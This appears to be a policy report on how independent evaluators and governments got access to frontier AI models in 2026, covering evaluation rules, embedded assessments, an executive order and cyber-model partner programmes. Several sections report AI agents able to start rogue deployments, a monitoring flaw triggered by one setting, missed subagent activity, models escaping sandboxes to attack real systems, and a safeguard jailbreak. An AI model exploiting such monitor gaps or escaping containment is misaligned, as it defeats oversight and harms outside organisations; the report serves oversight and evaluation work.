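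The Code also prohibits developers from storing or analysing an evaluator's test inputs and outputs without permission. A developer that keeps the questions could train its next model on them, even by accident, which would raise the model's scores without making it safer.

There are two exceptions to the requirement for outside evaluators. The first covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an older reference model whose risks the developer has found acceptable. The new model must create no materially different risk, score no higher on relevant benchmarks, and have no known differences that would materially increase the risk. The Code lets developers ignore small increases in ability that don't affect the risk. This exception suits a cheaper or smaller version of an existing model. A developer would struggle to use it for a new flagship model, which is usually sold mainly on its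 higher scores, although the developer makes the comparison itself.

The second exception applies when a developer can't find a qualified evaluator. The developer must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified any evaluators it identified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable. This exception seems easier to abuse, because few organisations can do the work and a developer could deter them by offering poor terms.

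### What evaluators got in 2026

The table lists several outside assessments of 2026 models and the systems around them. The assessments vary so much in purpose that readers learn very little from a phrase like "independently tested".

| Model or system | Evaluator | Time or amount | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | METR | After public release | Public evidence and a non-public supplement to Anthropic's risk report |
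| Best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | METR | February to March | The models, company answers to a questionnaire, non-public information on internal use |
| Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents | METR | 3 weeks, one person | On site, with live monitoring systems |
| GPT-5.5 | AISI | – | Could not verify the final safeguards |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Apollo | – | No reasoning traces |
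| OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face breach | METR and Redwood | 6 days | On site, with transcripts, but unable to query the model |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo | 3 days | The model and its reasoning traces |
| GPT-6 Astra | AISI | At least 999 runs | The model acting as an agent in simulated hacking exercises |

Apollo had three days with Astra, well short of the EU Code's 20 business days. METR had three weeks at Anthropic, or about 15 business days, and spent them on one part of the company's defences.

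In the four-company assessment, which was the broadest, METR examined the most capable models the companies were using internally and how they used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without people's knowledge. Evaluators who see only models that are about to launch could not have reached this conclusion. The companies had no right to approve METR's industry-wide publication, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

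### Working inside the company

In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators work inside a developer, usually in its offices, with access like that of an employee. They can examine the company's live systems, question its staff and read internal documents such as incident reports. *Embedded Assessments* recommends starting with three subjects:

- whether the company's monitors catch harmful actions by its own AI agents
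- whether security controls still contain the agents when the monitors fail
- whether models behave as intended throughout training and use

METR carried out the first such assessment over three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026. Its evaluator found that changing a single setting caused the monitoring system to misclassify an agent's activity, which made it much less likely that anyone would check that activity. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems. The evaluator also found that the monitors were missing the activity of subagents, which are helpers that an agent starts to do part of a task.

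In its account of the exercise, METR (2026) says that agents at Anthropic were sometimes in a position to set up a rogue deployment, but they would need information about the monitoring that models usually struggle to guess. So METR found real vulnerabilities but didn't show that a model would find them unaided.

Safety evaluators can quickly end up with more work than the available people can do, as happened in the OpenAI investigation. METR and Redwood had roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to examine. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which cost about $400,000 and were often unreliable. METR and Redwood also lacked direct access to data from OpenAI's infrastructure.

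Both companies' chief executives have since promised to go further. Anthropic's Dario Amodei committed to giving a team "ongoing access", desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's internal risk assessors. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised independent evaluators employee-like access. How much access evaluators actually get will depend largely on the written terms.

#### Devices, logging and vetting

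For security, *Embedded Assessments* suggests that evaluators use company-managed devices, log in with two-factor authentication and have only the permissions their work requires. The company could vet the evaluators, escort them in sensitive areas and limit what copies leave the building. It could have its lawyers review the evaluators' notes, or have a neutral third party hold them. It could also log the evaluators' activity, check for anything unusual and withdraw access quickly. Other industries already do much of this. Inspectors from the European Central Bank, for instance, work in a locked room at the bank they are inspecting, with read-only access to its systems.

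These measures make it easier for a company to let evaluators see a lot, but they also give the company considerable control. If it can read every note, it learns which weaknesses the evaluators are pursuing and may fix those before the evaluators finish testing. Logging everything could also conflict with the EU Code's rule against storing test inputs and outputs. A reasonable contract would let the company log which systems an evaluator opened and when, but require the evaluator's permission to keep the tests.

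The paper proposes that evaluators get the same access as senior staff doing similar work. Evaluators could ask for more, and the company would have to give a specific reason for refusing. This matters because nobody could have listed in advance all the access needed to find the flaws in Anthropic's monitoring.

#### Independence

An evaluator who hopes for another contract or a job from the developer has a reason to go easy on it. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association whose minimum conditions *Embedded Assessments* endorses, wants evaluators to keep editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest and avoid significant commercial ties to the developer. Their pay also shouldn't depend on the results.

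The paper considers two further safeguards from other industries. Evaluators could rotate between companies, and they could have to wait before joining a developer they had assessed or one of its competitors. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. A waiting period would also protect the developer, whose own engineers may be free to join a rival much sooner. But few people are qualified for this work, and long waiting periods would make them harder to recruit. Rotation would also make evaluators leave a company after they had learned how its systems work.

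*Embedded Assessments* nevertheless recommends a continuous presence, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. This is most justified for monitoring systems, which companies change so often that a report can be out of date within months. But evaluators who spend years in the same office as the people they assess may grow too friendly with them. The paper suggests that colleagues from outside the company could regularly check their findings, which would help but require still more qualified people.

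Another concern is legal. A US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could do the same with an AI evaluator's files. As long as embedded assessments are voluntary, only companies that accept them take on this risk. This is a fair objection to relying on volunteers, but a weak objection to the assessments themselves, since they are meant to uncover problems.

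### How much access is too much?

Hurel and colleagues at RUSI drew on three workshops and advice from 39 experts to assess which kinds of access create which security risks. A high rating means an attack would be much harder without that kind of access. A medium rating means the access makes the attack meaningfully easier, and a low rating means it contributes little or only indirectly. Dashes mark combinations they left unrated.

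| Access to | Theft of model | Rebuilding its abilities | Altering model | Bypassing safeguards | Use for real-world harm | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Access that outlives the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Internals, read only | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
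| Internals, with changes | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and connected systems | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

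The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues describe as indicative, and some of the attacks are hypothetical. The ratings also don't show how likely an honest evaluator is to cause a leak. Still, the matrix is useful for seeing what a particular request adds.

It also exposes a disagreement about fine-tuning. The matrix counts fine-tuning as changing the model's internals, which is its riskiest kind of access. Charnock and colleagues include it in AL2, which they think is unlikely to pose significant security risks and is "clearly within reach" for developers today. Much of the disagreement probably comes from different assumptions about controls. The matrix rates what an attacker could do with the access, while Charnock and colleagues assume that the developer keeps the model on its own servers and limits how evaluators reach it. If an evaluator fine-tunes a separate copy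 there and the developer deletes it afterwards, the public model is unchanged. A poorly guarded copy with its safeguards removed would still be dangerous while it existed.

An older leak supports keeping the model on the developer's servers. In February 2023, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers. The full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, and Meta could not recall it. White-box evaluators don't necessarily need a copy, because they can study a model's internals through a controlled interface or on the developer's premises.

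The matrix also suggests that developers could give evaluators more time without adding much security risk. Extending access from three days to twenty doesn't reveal a new kind of information. It gives someone longer to steal an evaluator's login, or to slowly collect enough outputs to imitate the model, but developers can limit both risks with expiring credentials and checks for unusual use. The main drawback is a later launch. Security is therefore a reasonable ground for refusing to share training data, but a much less convincing one for limiting a test to three days.

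Hurel and colleagues recommend controls for each risk. They give developers sole responsibility for the technical controls, including secure computing environments that block exports and credentials that expire automatically. Responsibility for most of the contractual controls is shared, such as destroying data after the test, reporting breaches promptly and telling the developer about dangerous abilities within a fixed number of hours. Hurel and colleagues also suggest legal protection for good-faith research, so that evaluators aren't afraid to test properly.

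### When tests reach real systems

Tests can cause harm other than leaks. In 2026, AI models in cybersecurity tests attacked real organisations because the test environment was misconfigured.

In Anthropic's three incidents, the misunderstanding with Irregular had left the test machines online, and nobody noticed at first that Claude models had entered other organisations' live systems. In August, news reports revealed that one of Meta's models had also reached the internet through a misconfigured test environment and compromised another company's systems. OpenAI's models, by contrast, breached Hugging Face after exploiting a flaw to break out of their sandbox. Correct settings would have prevented the Anthropic and Meta incidents, while OpenAI needed a stronger sandbox and better monitoring.

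Telling the model to stay offline isn't enough. Even under clear instructions, Astra took malicious actions in 0.4% of runs. At that rate, 100,000 runs with an open connection would produce about 400 malicious actions, and Anthropic's review covered more than 100,000 runs.

These cases suggest that any contract covering cyber tests should name one party as responsible for isolating the environment, since a misunderstanding is most likely when each side thinks the other is doing it. The contract should also require someone who didn't build the environment to confirm that it is closed before the first run and after every change. Finally, it should require a person to watch the tests live, with the authority to stop them, which would have helped in the incidents that went unnoticed.

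If a model enters another company's systems, that company needs to know as urgently as the developer and evaluator do. The notification terms that Hurel and colleagues propose cover only the developer and evaluator, so the contract should also say who will contact the company, how soon, and which records both parties must keep so that the company can find out what happened.

The agreement also needs to say who pays if a test harms a third party. *Embedded Assessments* proposes a legal protection in which the developer promises not to take action against evaluators who stay within the agreed scope. That promise doesn't bind a hospital or bank that the model has attacked. A small non-profit evaluator could face a claim it couldn't pay, so the developer should either cover such claims or run the riskiest tests on its own machines.

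## Government access before release

Government testers do much the same work as METR or Apollo, but their government can also force a model off the market. The US government used that power against Anthropic in June 2026, and two weeks later it got OpenAI to limit a launch. Ten days before the action against Anthropic, President Trump had signed an order describing government testing as voluntary.

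### The testing agreements

The main US tester is CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, and it has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. On 5 May 2026, it announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

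By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased leading models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Classified testing is a government's clearest advantage over a private evaluator, since officials could, for example, try a model on an attack method they aren't allowed to describe to the developer.

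NIST's announcement mentions no minimum testing time, no duty to publish results and no power to delay a launch. On those terms, a developer that disliked CAISI's findings could release the model anyway.

### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking, and some officials began to want more than these agreements. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug", according to the legal journal Just Security. In May the White House briefed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Reflection AI on a planned order (Reuters, *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review*, 2026). Trump withdrew the order hours before the signing ceremony because of concerns that it would slow American companies in their race with China.

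That draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners got it. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. On 2 June, Trump signed a version with 30 days.

The difference between 30 and 90 days matters a great deal at the pace of model releases in 2026. OpenAI gave its first customers GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. To allow the full 90 days, it would have had to give officials Astra by 5 June, three weeks before it previewed its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Officials would probably have been testing something quite unlike the final product. With 30 days, the date would have been 4 August.

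Section 3 of the order, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up the following process:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models, along with a threshold. A model that passes the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.
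2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still working on qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government work together to select those partners. The stated purpose is "to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure".

The government's 30 days come before release to the partners, not the public, although some news reports did not clearly distinguish the two. The partners then get their own period of early access, and the order does not limit how long it lasts. If the government took its full 30 days and the partners then had two weeks, the public would wait 44 days.

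The threshold covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking wouldn't qualify. The order also calls for "appropriate" terms on confidentiality, security, insider risk, intellectual property and the government's use of the model, but leaves officials and developers to work out the details. In particular, it doesn't settle whether an agency that finds software flaws may keep them for its own operations.

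Under the final clause of section 3, which both critics and the White House have quoted, nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, permit or clearance for new models. Officials therefore can't use section 3 as the legal basis for such a requirement, but the clause doesn't ban licensing under other powers. Section 5 leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, including export controls. It also rules out any right that a company could enforce in court, so a business that officials kept off the partner list couldn't sue under the order.

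### The block on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, to a small number of cyber defenders. The US government, the UK's AISI and several private organisations had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive barring every foreign national from both models. The ban applied even inside the United States, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone. It complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the directive gave no details of the security concern.

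The concern turned out to be a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

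Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it named the models it had tested, while the government at first gave the company only verbal evidence. If Anthropic is right, the block removed very little danger, because anyone who wanted this kind of help could get it elsewhere. Barring foreigners was also an odd response to a jailbreak, since an American criminal could use it just as well. Officials presumably chose that response because export control was the power they had available.

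Some people thought the government had overreacted, but David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused Anthropic of recklessness in releasing Fable 5, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026).

On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked more harmless coding requests than before.

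The Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic's own list includes:

- earlier and fuller government access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards
- company staff to work beside the government's testers
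- prompt warning of serious jailbreaks
- a large allocation of computing power for government research

Anthropic described these as a mix of existing work and new proposals. But it made them while its best product was off the market, which is hard to reconcile with a voluntary framework.

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a way to score jailbreaks, so that governments would have an agreed standard for when to act. The draft has four criteria: how much capability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first. It might score higher on the last two, since it essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws.

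### The preview of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI had planned a general launch of GPT-5.6 for 26 June, the day some organisations got Mythos 5 back. Instead, at the government's request, it gave the models to a small group of partners. OpenAI argued in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this arrangement shouldn't become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It agreed to the request because it thought this was the best way to get to a wide release within weeks.

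Bloomberg counted 20 partners with access through Amazon's Bedrock cloud service, according to The Stack. OpenAI also offered the preview through its own interface, so the total may have been higher. News reports called the partners government-approved, but OpenAI wrote only that it had shared their participation with the government. Its wording leaves unclear whether officials could remove partners from the list or only see it, and letting them remove partners would be a much larger concession.

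OpenAI assessed Sol as below the "Critical" level for cyber risk. The model had found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, and some of the building blocks of an attack, but hadn't put together a complete working exploit by itself. The government had no finished threshold of its own because the benchmark wasn't due until August.

CAISI ran more tests during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI permission to proceed (*Scoop*, 2026). OpenAI widened the preview globally that day, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*, and released the models to everyone on 9 July.

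A White House official rejected the phrase "green light". "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

### Gold Eagle and the choice of partners

Later in July, CNBC reported that the White House was choosing early users. Its report centred on Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, Anthropic's partner list for Project Glasswing and OpenAI's for Daybreak would need explicit government approval through Gold Eagle.

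The order does provide for a clearinghouse, but Section 2 gives it the job of coordinating the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, and includes nothing about choosing who gets a model. Combining the two jobs has some logic, since officials who know which hospitals or utilities have unpatched systems also know who most needs a powerful model. But it would also concentrate a lot of influence in one office.

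The evidence for this is fairly thin. CNBC relied on two unnamed people for its main claim, and The Next Web attributes the part about Gold Eagle to only one of them. Later articles elsewhere mostly repeat CNBC, so they add little support. The White House denied that it approves releases, but that doesn't rule out a say over the partner lists, and Section 3 openly provides for one.

### The August framework

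The White House finished its framework by the order's deadline of 1 August, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), and officials went over it with selected companies on 4 August. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. The White House did not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders know about it mainly from people who attended the meetings or heard about them.

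The fullest account of the framework is in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework applies to closed models, which developers keep on their own systems, if the models have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. Axios' sources said it doesn't clearly define either condition. "National security risks" could cover far more than the hacking ability described in the order.

The framework limits employees' access to the model during the 30-day review. It is unclear from Axios' account whether this means the government's employees, the developer's or both. Limiting access for government staff would be an ordinary precaution against leaks, but limiting it for the developer's staff would be a much bigger demand, because AI companies now use their newest models for much of their own work.

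The models must be kept in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them. The logs are more important because officials from several agencies take part in the review, and each extra office is another place from which a model or a test result could leak. The public accounts also don't cover who may read the logs.

Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, which makes each day of review more likely to delay the launch.

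#### Why leave out open models?

The framework excludes open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and does not restrict them after release. Their developers avoid a wait that may apply to closed competitors. This seems backwards for safety, since a check before release matters more for a model that nobody can recall afterwards.

The exclusion has practical reasons. Many of the best open models are Chinese. The framework depends on companies wanting to stay in the US government's "good graces", and China doesn't care about that, according to a source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). A rule for open models might therefore slow only the American ones. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials were nevertheless considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

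### How long the windows lasted

The table gives the dates on which customers got each model, so it leaves out testers. The later releases are there for comparison.

| Model | First customers | General release | Window or interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 9 June, and again on 1 July | No priority window; offline for 19 days |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June | None | Offline for 14 days for the first US organisations, longer for others |
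| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June | 9 July | 13 days |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 1 September | 0 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Planned for the next few days | A few days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | Same day | 0 days |

GPT-5.6 Sol's 13-day priority window is the clearest case of one created at the government's request. Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, but that was a recall, since the public had already had the model for three days. Mythos 5 was never meant for general release. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, was still available only to vetted partners in September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

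None of these figures shows how long the government had a model. Anthropic mentions only "the weeks leading up to" Fable's launch, and OpenAI says it previewed GPT-5.6's capabilities to officials but doesn't say when. So it's unclear whether the government has ever used its full 30 days, or whether it finished its tests in time for a developer to act on the results.

The later releases don't show how much control the government kept. OpenAI may have skipped a priority window for GPT-6.2 Astra because officials had no objection, because they had already reviewed the model, or because the company hadn't asked them.

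### The case for government review

The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order mainly as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and protect critical infrastructure while keeping the United States ahead in AI. Applied to early access, this is the familiar argument that defenders need time to patch. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which a developer choosing its own partners might overlook in favour of large customers.

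A government may also be better placed than a developer to judge the danger, because it knows more about foreign hackers and doesn't lose sales when a launch is delayed. Just Security's article on the order adds in its favour that any future mandatory system would need a government benchmark that can measure dangerous cyber capabilities. The article criticises the administration for being unwilling to make the review binding.

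The delays so far have also been fairly short. A thirteen-day delay is easy to justify if CAISI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol found a serious weakness that OpenAI then fixed. Whether this happened isn't public, so the benefit of the tests is much harder to estimate than the delay.

The Fable 5 case weakens the argument for testing before release. The US government took part in the tests before launch, yet it blocked the model three days after launch because of a finding made by someone else. Either the testers missed the jailbreak technique, or other officials judged it more harshly than the testers would have. An agreed threshold would help with the second problem. More testing time might help with the first, although Anthropic doubts that anyone can make a model impossible to jailbreak.

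### Objections and the government's reply

#### Secrecy

There are good reasons to classify the benchmark. Publishing it could show attackers which techniques the government worries about, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. These reasons don't apply to the procedural rules, such as how a company applies, how long officials have to answer and who hears a complaint. The case for hiding the partner list is that attackers might target anyone known to have a powerful model. But AI companies have often named their early partners in launch announcements, which suggests they are not very worried about this.

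In August, the White House's reported position was that only the participating companies would see the framework. In September, an official said the White House was still working with industry to put it into practice, according to another of Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what the public didn't know about it, including which models it covered.

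#### Advantage to incumbents

Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that secrecy helps the large companies because they have read the rules. Officials left most open-source developers out of the preview, and a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wants the White House to publish the text. A start-up whose model is near the threshold can't plan a launch around rules it hasn't seen, which may reasonably worry its investors.

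But the large companies also bear most of the burden. Axios' sources expected the framework to leave out many companies with less advanced systems, and those companies can launch whenever they like. Early users, such as a bank that gets a model two weeks before its rivals, probably gain a greater advantage than developers do.

#### Voluntary in name

The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the arrangement amounts to licensing and that the export controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer. OpenAI accepted the limited preview two weeks after those controls began. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called the preview "bad news" and told staff that the company didn't see a government-curated list as sustainable, according to Quartz (2026).

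The White House replies that section 3 rules out mandatory licensing and that every test and meeting is voluntary. The text of the order largely supports this, and OpenAI could legally have refused the request. But a company deciding whether to refuse would consider what had just happened to Anthropic, and the order did not change the power used against Anthropic. The critics seem right about June and July. Their case is weaker for the autumn, when OpenAI and Anthropic both released major models with little or no visible delay.

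The legal basis for the threat is also doubtful. According to a second Just Security article, a mandatory permit would need authority from Congress, and courts would quickly stop an attempt to impose one without it. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that export-control law doesn't easily cover the Fable block. One possible theory relied on the "deemed export" rule, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as sending it abroad. But a model's future answers don't exist yet, and the Commerce bureau that runs export controls has said that potential access to technology doesn't count as a release of it. Commerce could instead have tried to add the models to its list of controlled items, but in 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights.

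Anthropic complied immediately and Commerce lifted the controls 18 days later, which left little time for a court to consider them. A company that loses a fifth of a quarter's sales while waiting for a judge may prefer to negotiate even if it expects to win.

#### Who gets in, and why

With no public criteria for trusted partners, nobody can check whether officials chose them for security reasons. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of an administration that approves the Republican National Committee for early access before an election but not its Democratic counterpart. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but outsiders would have no way of finding out if it had.

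The government's motives are already hard to judge in Anthropic's case. The Department of Defense had been in a legal fight with the company since February and was trying to designate it a "supply chain risk". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the block arbitrary and said it was hard to tell whether safety or dislike of Anthropic was the reason. Altman also confirmed that OpenAI was discussing a possible government stake in the company. If the government took a stake, officials would be reviewing models from a company it partly owned and from that company's competitors.

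Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate. Much of the dispute is therefore about who should set the rules and whether anyone else can see them.

### What allied governments and the EU got

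Britain got the best early access of the allies whose access is on record. AISI tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and it tested GPT-6 Astra before that model's release in September, a month after the White House finished its framework. The framework evidently didn't prevent OpenAI from sharing Astra with a foreign government, although it isn't public whether Astra counted as a covered model.

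That access did not protect Britain from the export directive in June, which also applied to nationals of allied countries (SiliconANGLE, *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*, 2026). A British or Japanese bank that had been using Mythos 5 to find its own weaknesses would have had to stop. When the US government relaxed the directive for Mythos 5, US organisations came first. Some could use the model again on 26 June, but on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners.

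Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was still unclear after the August meetings whether an allied government can become a "trusted partner". In October, Conner raised the possibility that the framework might instead prevent developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

The EU has legal rights to information, but there is less evidence that it got early access. Under the AI Act, providers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to regulators, but these reports come too late to give European defenders a head start. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's account of the summer's releases mentions access for EU institutions. The EU's Code of Practice can influence how companies test models, but the EU couldn't keep Fable 5 available to Europeans in June when the US government wanted it withdrawn.

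### Bills in Congress

Several senators wrote to the administration over the summer asking about the framework. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive branch temporarily restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, review by the courts and possibly a congressional override. It described two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these issues.

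By 4 December there were three major proposals on frontier AI, none of them law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how far they go:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
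- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, which is the kind of licensing that the White House says it doesn't practise.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

Any of these would give the government a firmer legal basis than export controls, but none would do so soon. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress had passed it that week, the unpublished framework could have remained the main federal process for early access until mid-2028.

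## Choosing the partners who get restricted models

On 7 April 2026, two months before the White House issued its order, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a group of companies and non-profits that maintain widely used software, under the name Project Glasswing. It considered the model too dangerous to release publicly. OpenAI has a similar system for its cyber models. The developers make most of the decisions about who gets access, although the US government helps to vet applicants for Anthropic's least restricted tier and may influence the partner lists.

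### How Glasswing grew

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations got the model. Anthropic described them as building or maintaining critical software but didn't explain why it chose them over others. Open-source maintainers could apply through a separate programme.

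Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens (pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. In return, partners were to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source code, and to share what they learned with one another "to the extent they're able". Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) comes closer to giving a criterion, saying that for most partners the company estimated a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Techzine, citing the Financial Times, reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, were among those admitted. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* put the total at more than 200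 companies and governments, and reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for a place.

Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations and people would eventually need such a model, too many to pick by hand. In October it merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which until then had let vetted security teams use the weaker Opus and Sonnet models with reduced safeguards. The new version has three tiers, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the rules.

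| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to attacks, studying malware, confirming flaws | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Authorised test attacks on power grids, flight systems or interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Evidence | Identity or business check, description of the work | Also proof of a professional testing team | Also authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team access blocks |
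| Security | Multi-factor login, access keys replaced weekly | Also background checks, company-controlled devices and network controls | Also single sign-on and malware protection |
| Users per organisation | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | 2 days | 2 weeks, currently longer | None |

Every tier includes the Mythos models, with safeguards that loosen from left to right. An independent bug hunter with a passport and a paid subscription can now apply for access to a class of model that only about 50 organisations had in April.

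At every tier, Anthropic prohibits extortion, election interference and attacks that destroy data on a large scale, and it normally keeps users' data to look for misuse. Approval covers only work on the member's own systems and independent bug hunting, so a security firm that wants to use the model for clients needs a separate approval for each service.

Existing Glasswing members moved to the Specialized tier. Some, such as the chip maker Nvidia, don't obviously fit its description, and Anthropic tells new applicants that most organisations defending critical infrastructure don't need this tier. Unless Anthropic checked the old members against the new criteria, being chosen early gave them a lasting advantage.

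### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI called its system Trusted Access for Cyber before adopting the name Daybreak. In the spring it had two main levels. According to SecurityBrief UK, most approved defenders used GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals. A smaller group got GPT-5.5-Cyber, which was trained to be more permissive, under stricter verification and monitoring. In August OpenAI introduced the Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red tiers and a newer model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, also limited to approved users (TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*).

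OpenAI requires individuals to verify their identity, use hardware security keys and turn on extra account protection. Organisations can instead attest that their staff log in with a phishing-resistant method. When deciding on a request, OpenAI considers identity, risk, the intended use and "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". That last factor leaves a lot of room for judgement. A company whose product protects ten thousand customers would presumably do well on it, but a hospital that only wants to protect itself might not.

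The number of people OpenAI has admitted is less clear. AlgeriaTech reported only "thousands of verified defenders" for the spring version. OpenAI has also gone directly to governments, offering Daybreak to Ukraine in September. In November it disclosed that NATO had used up to 300 billion tokens a month (OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*).

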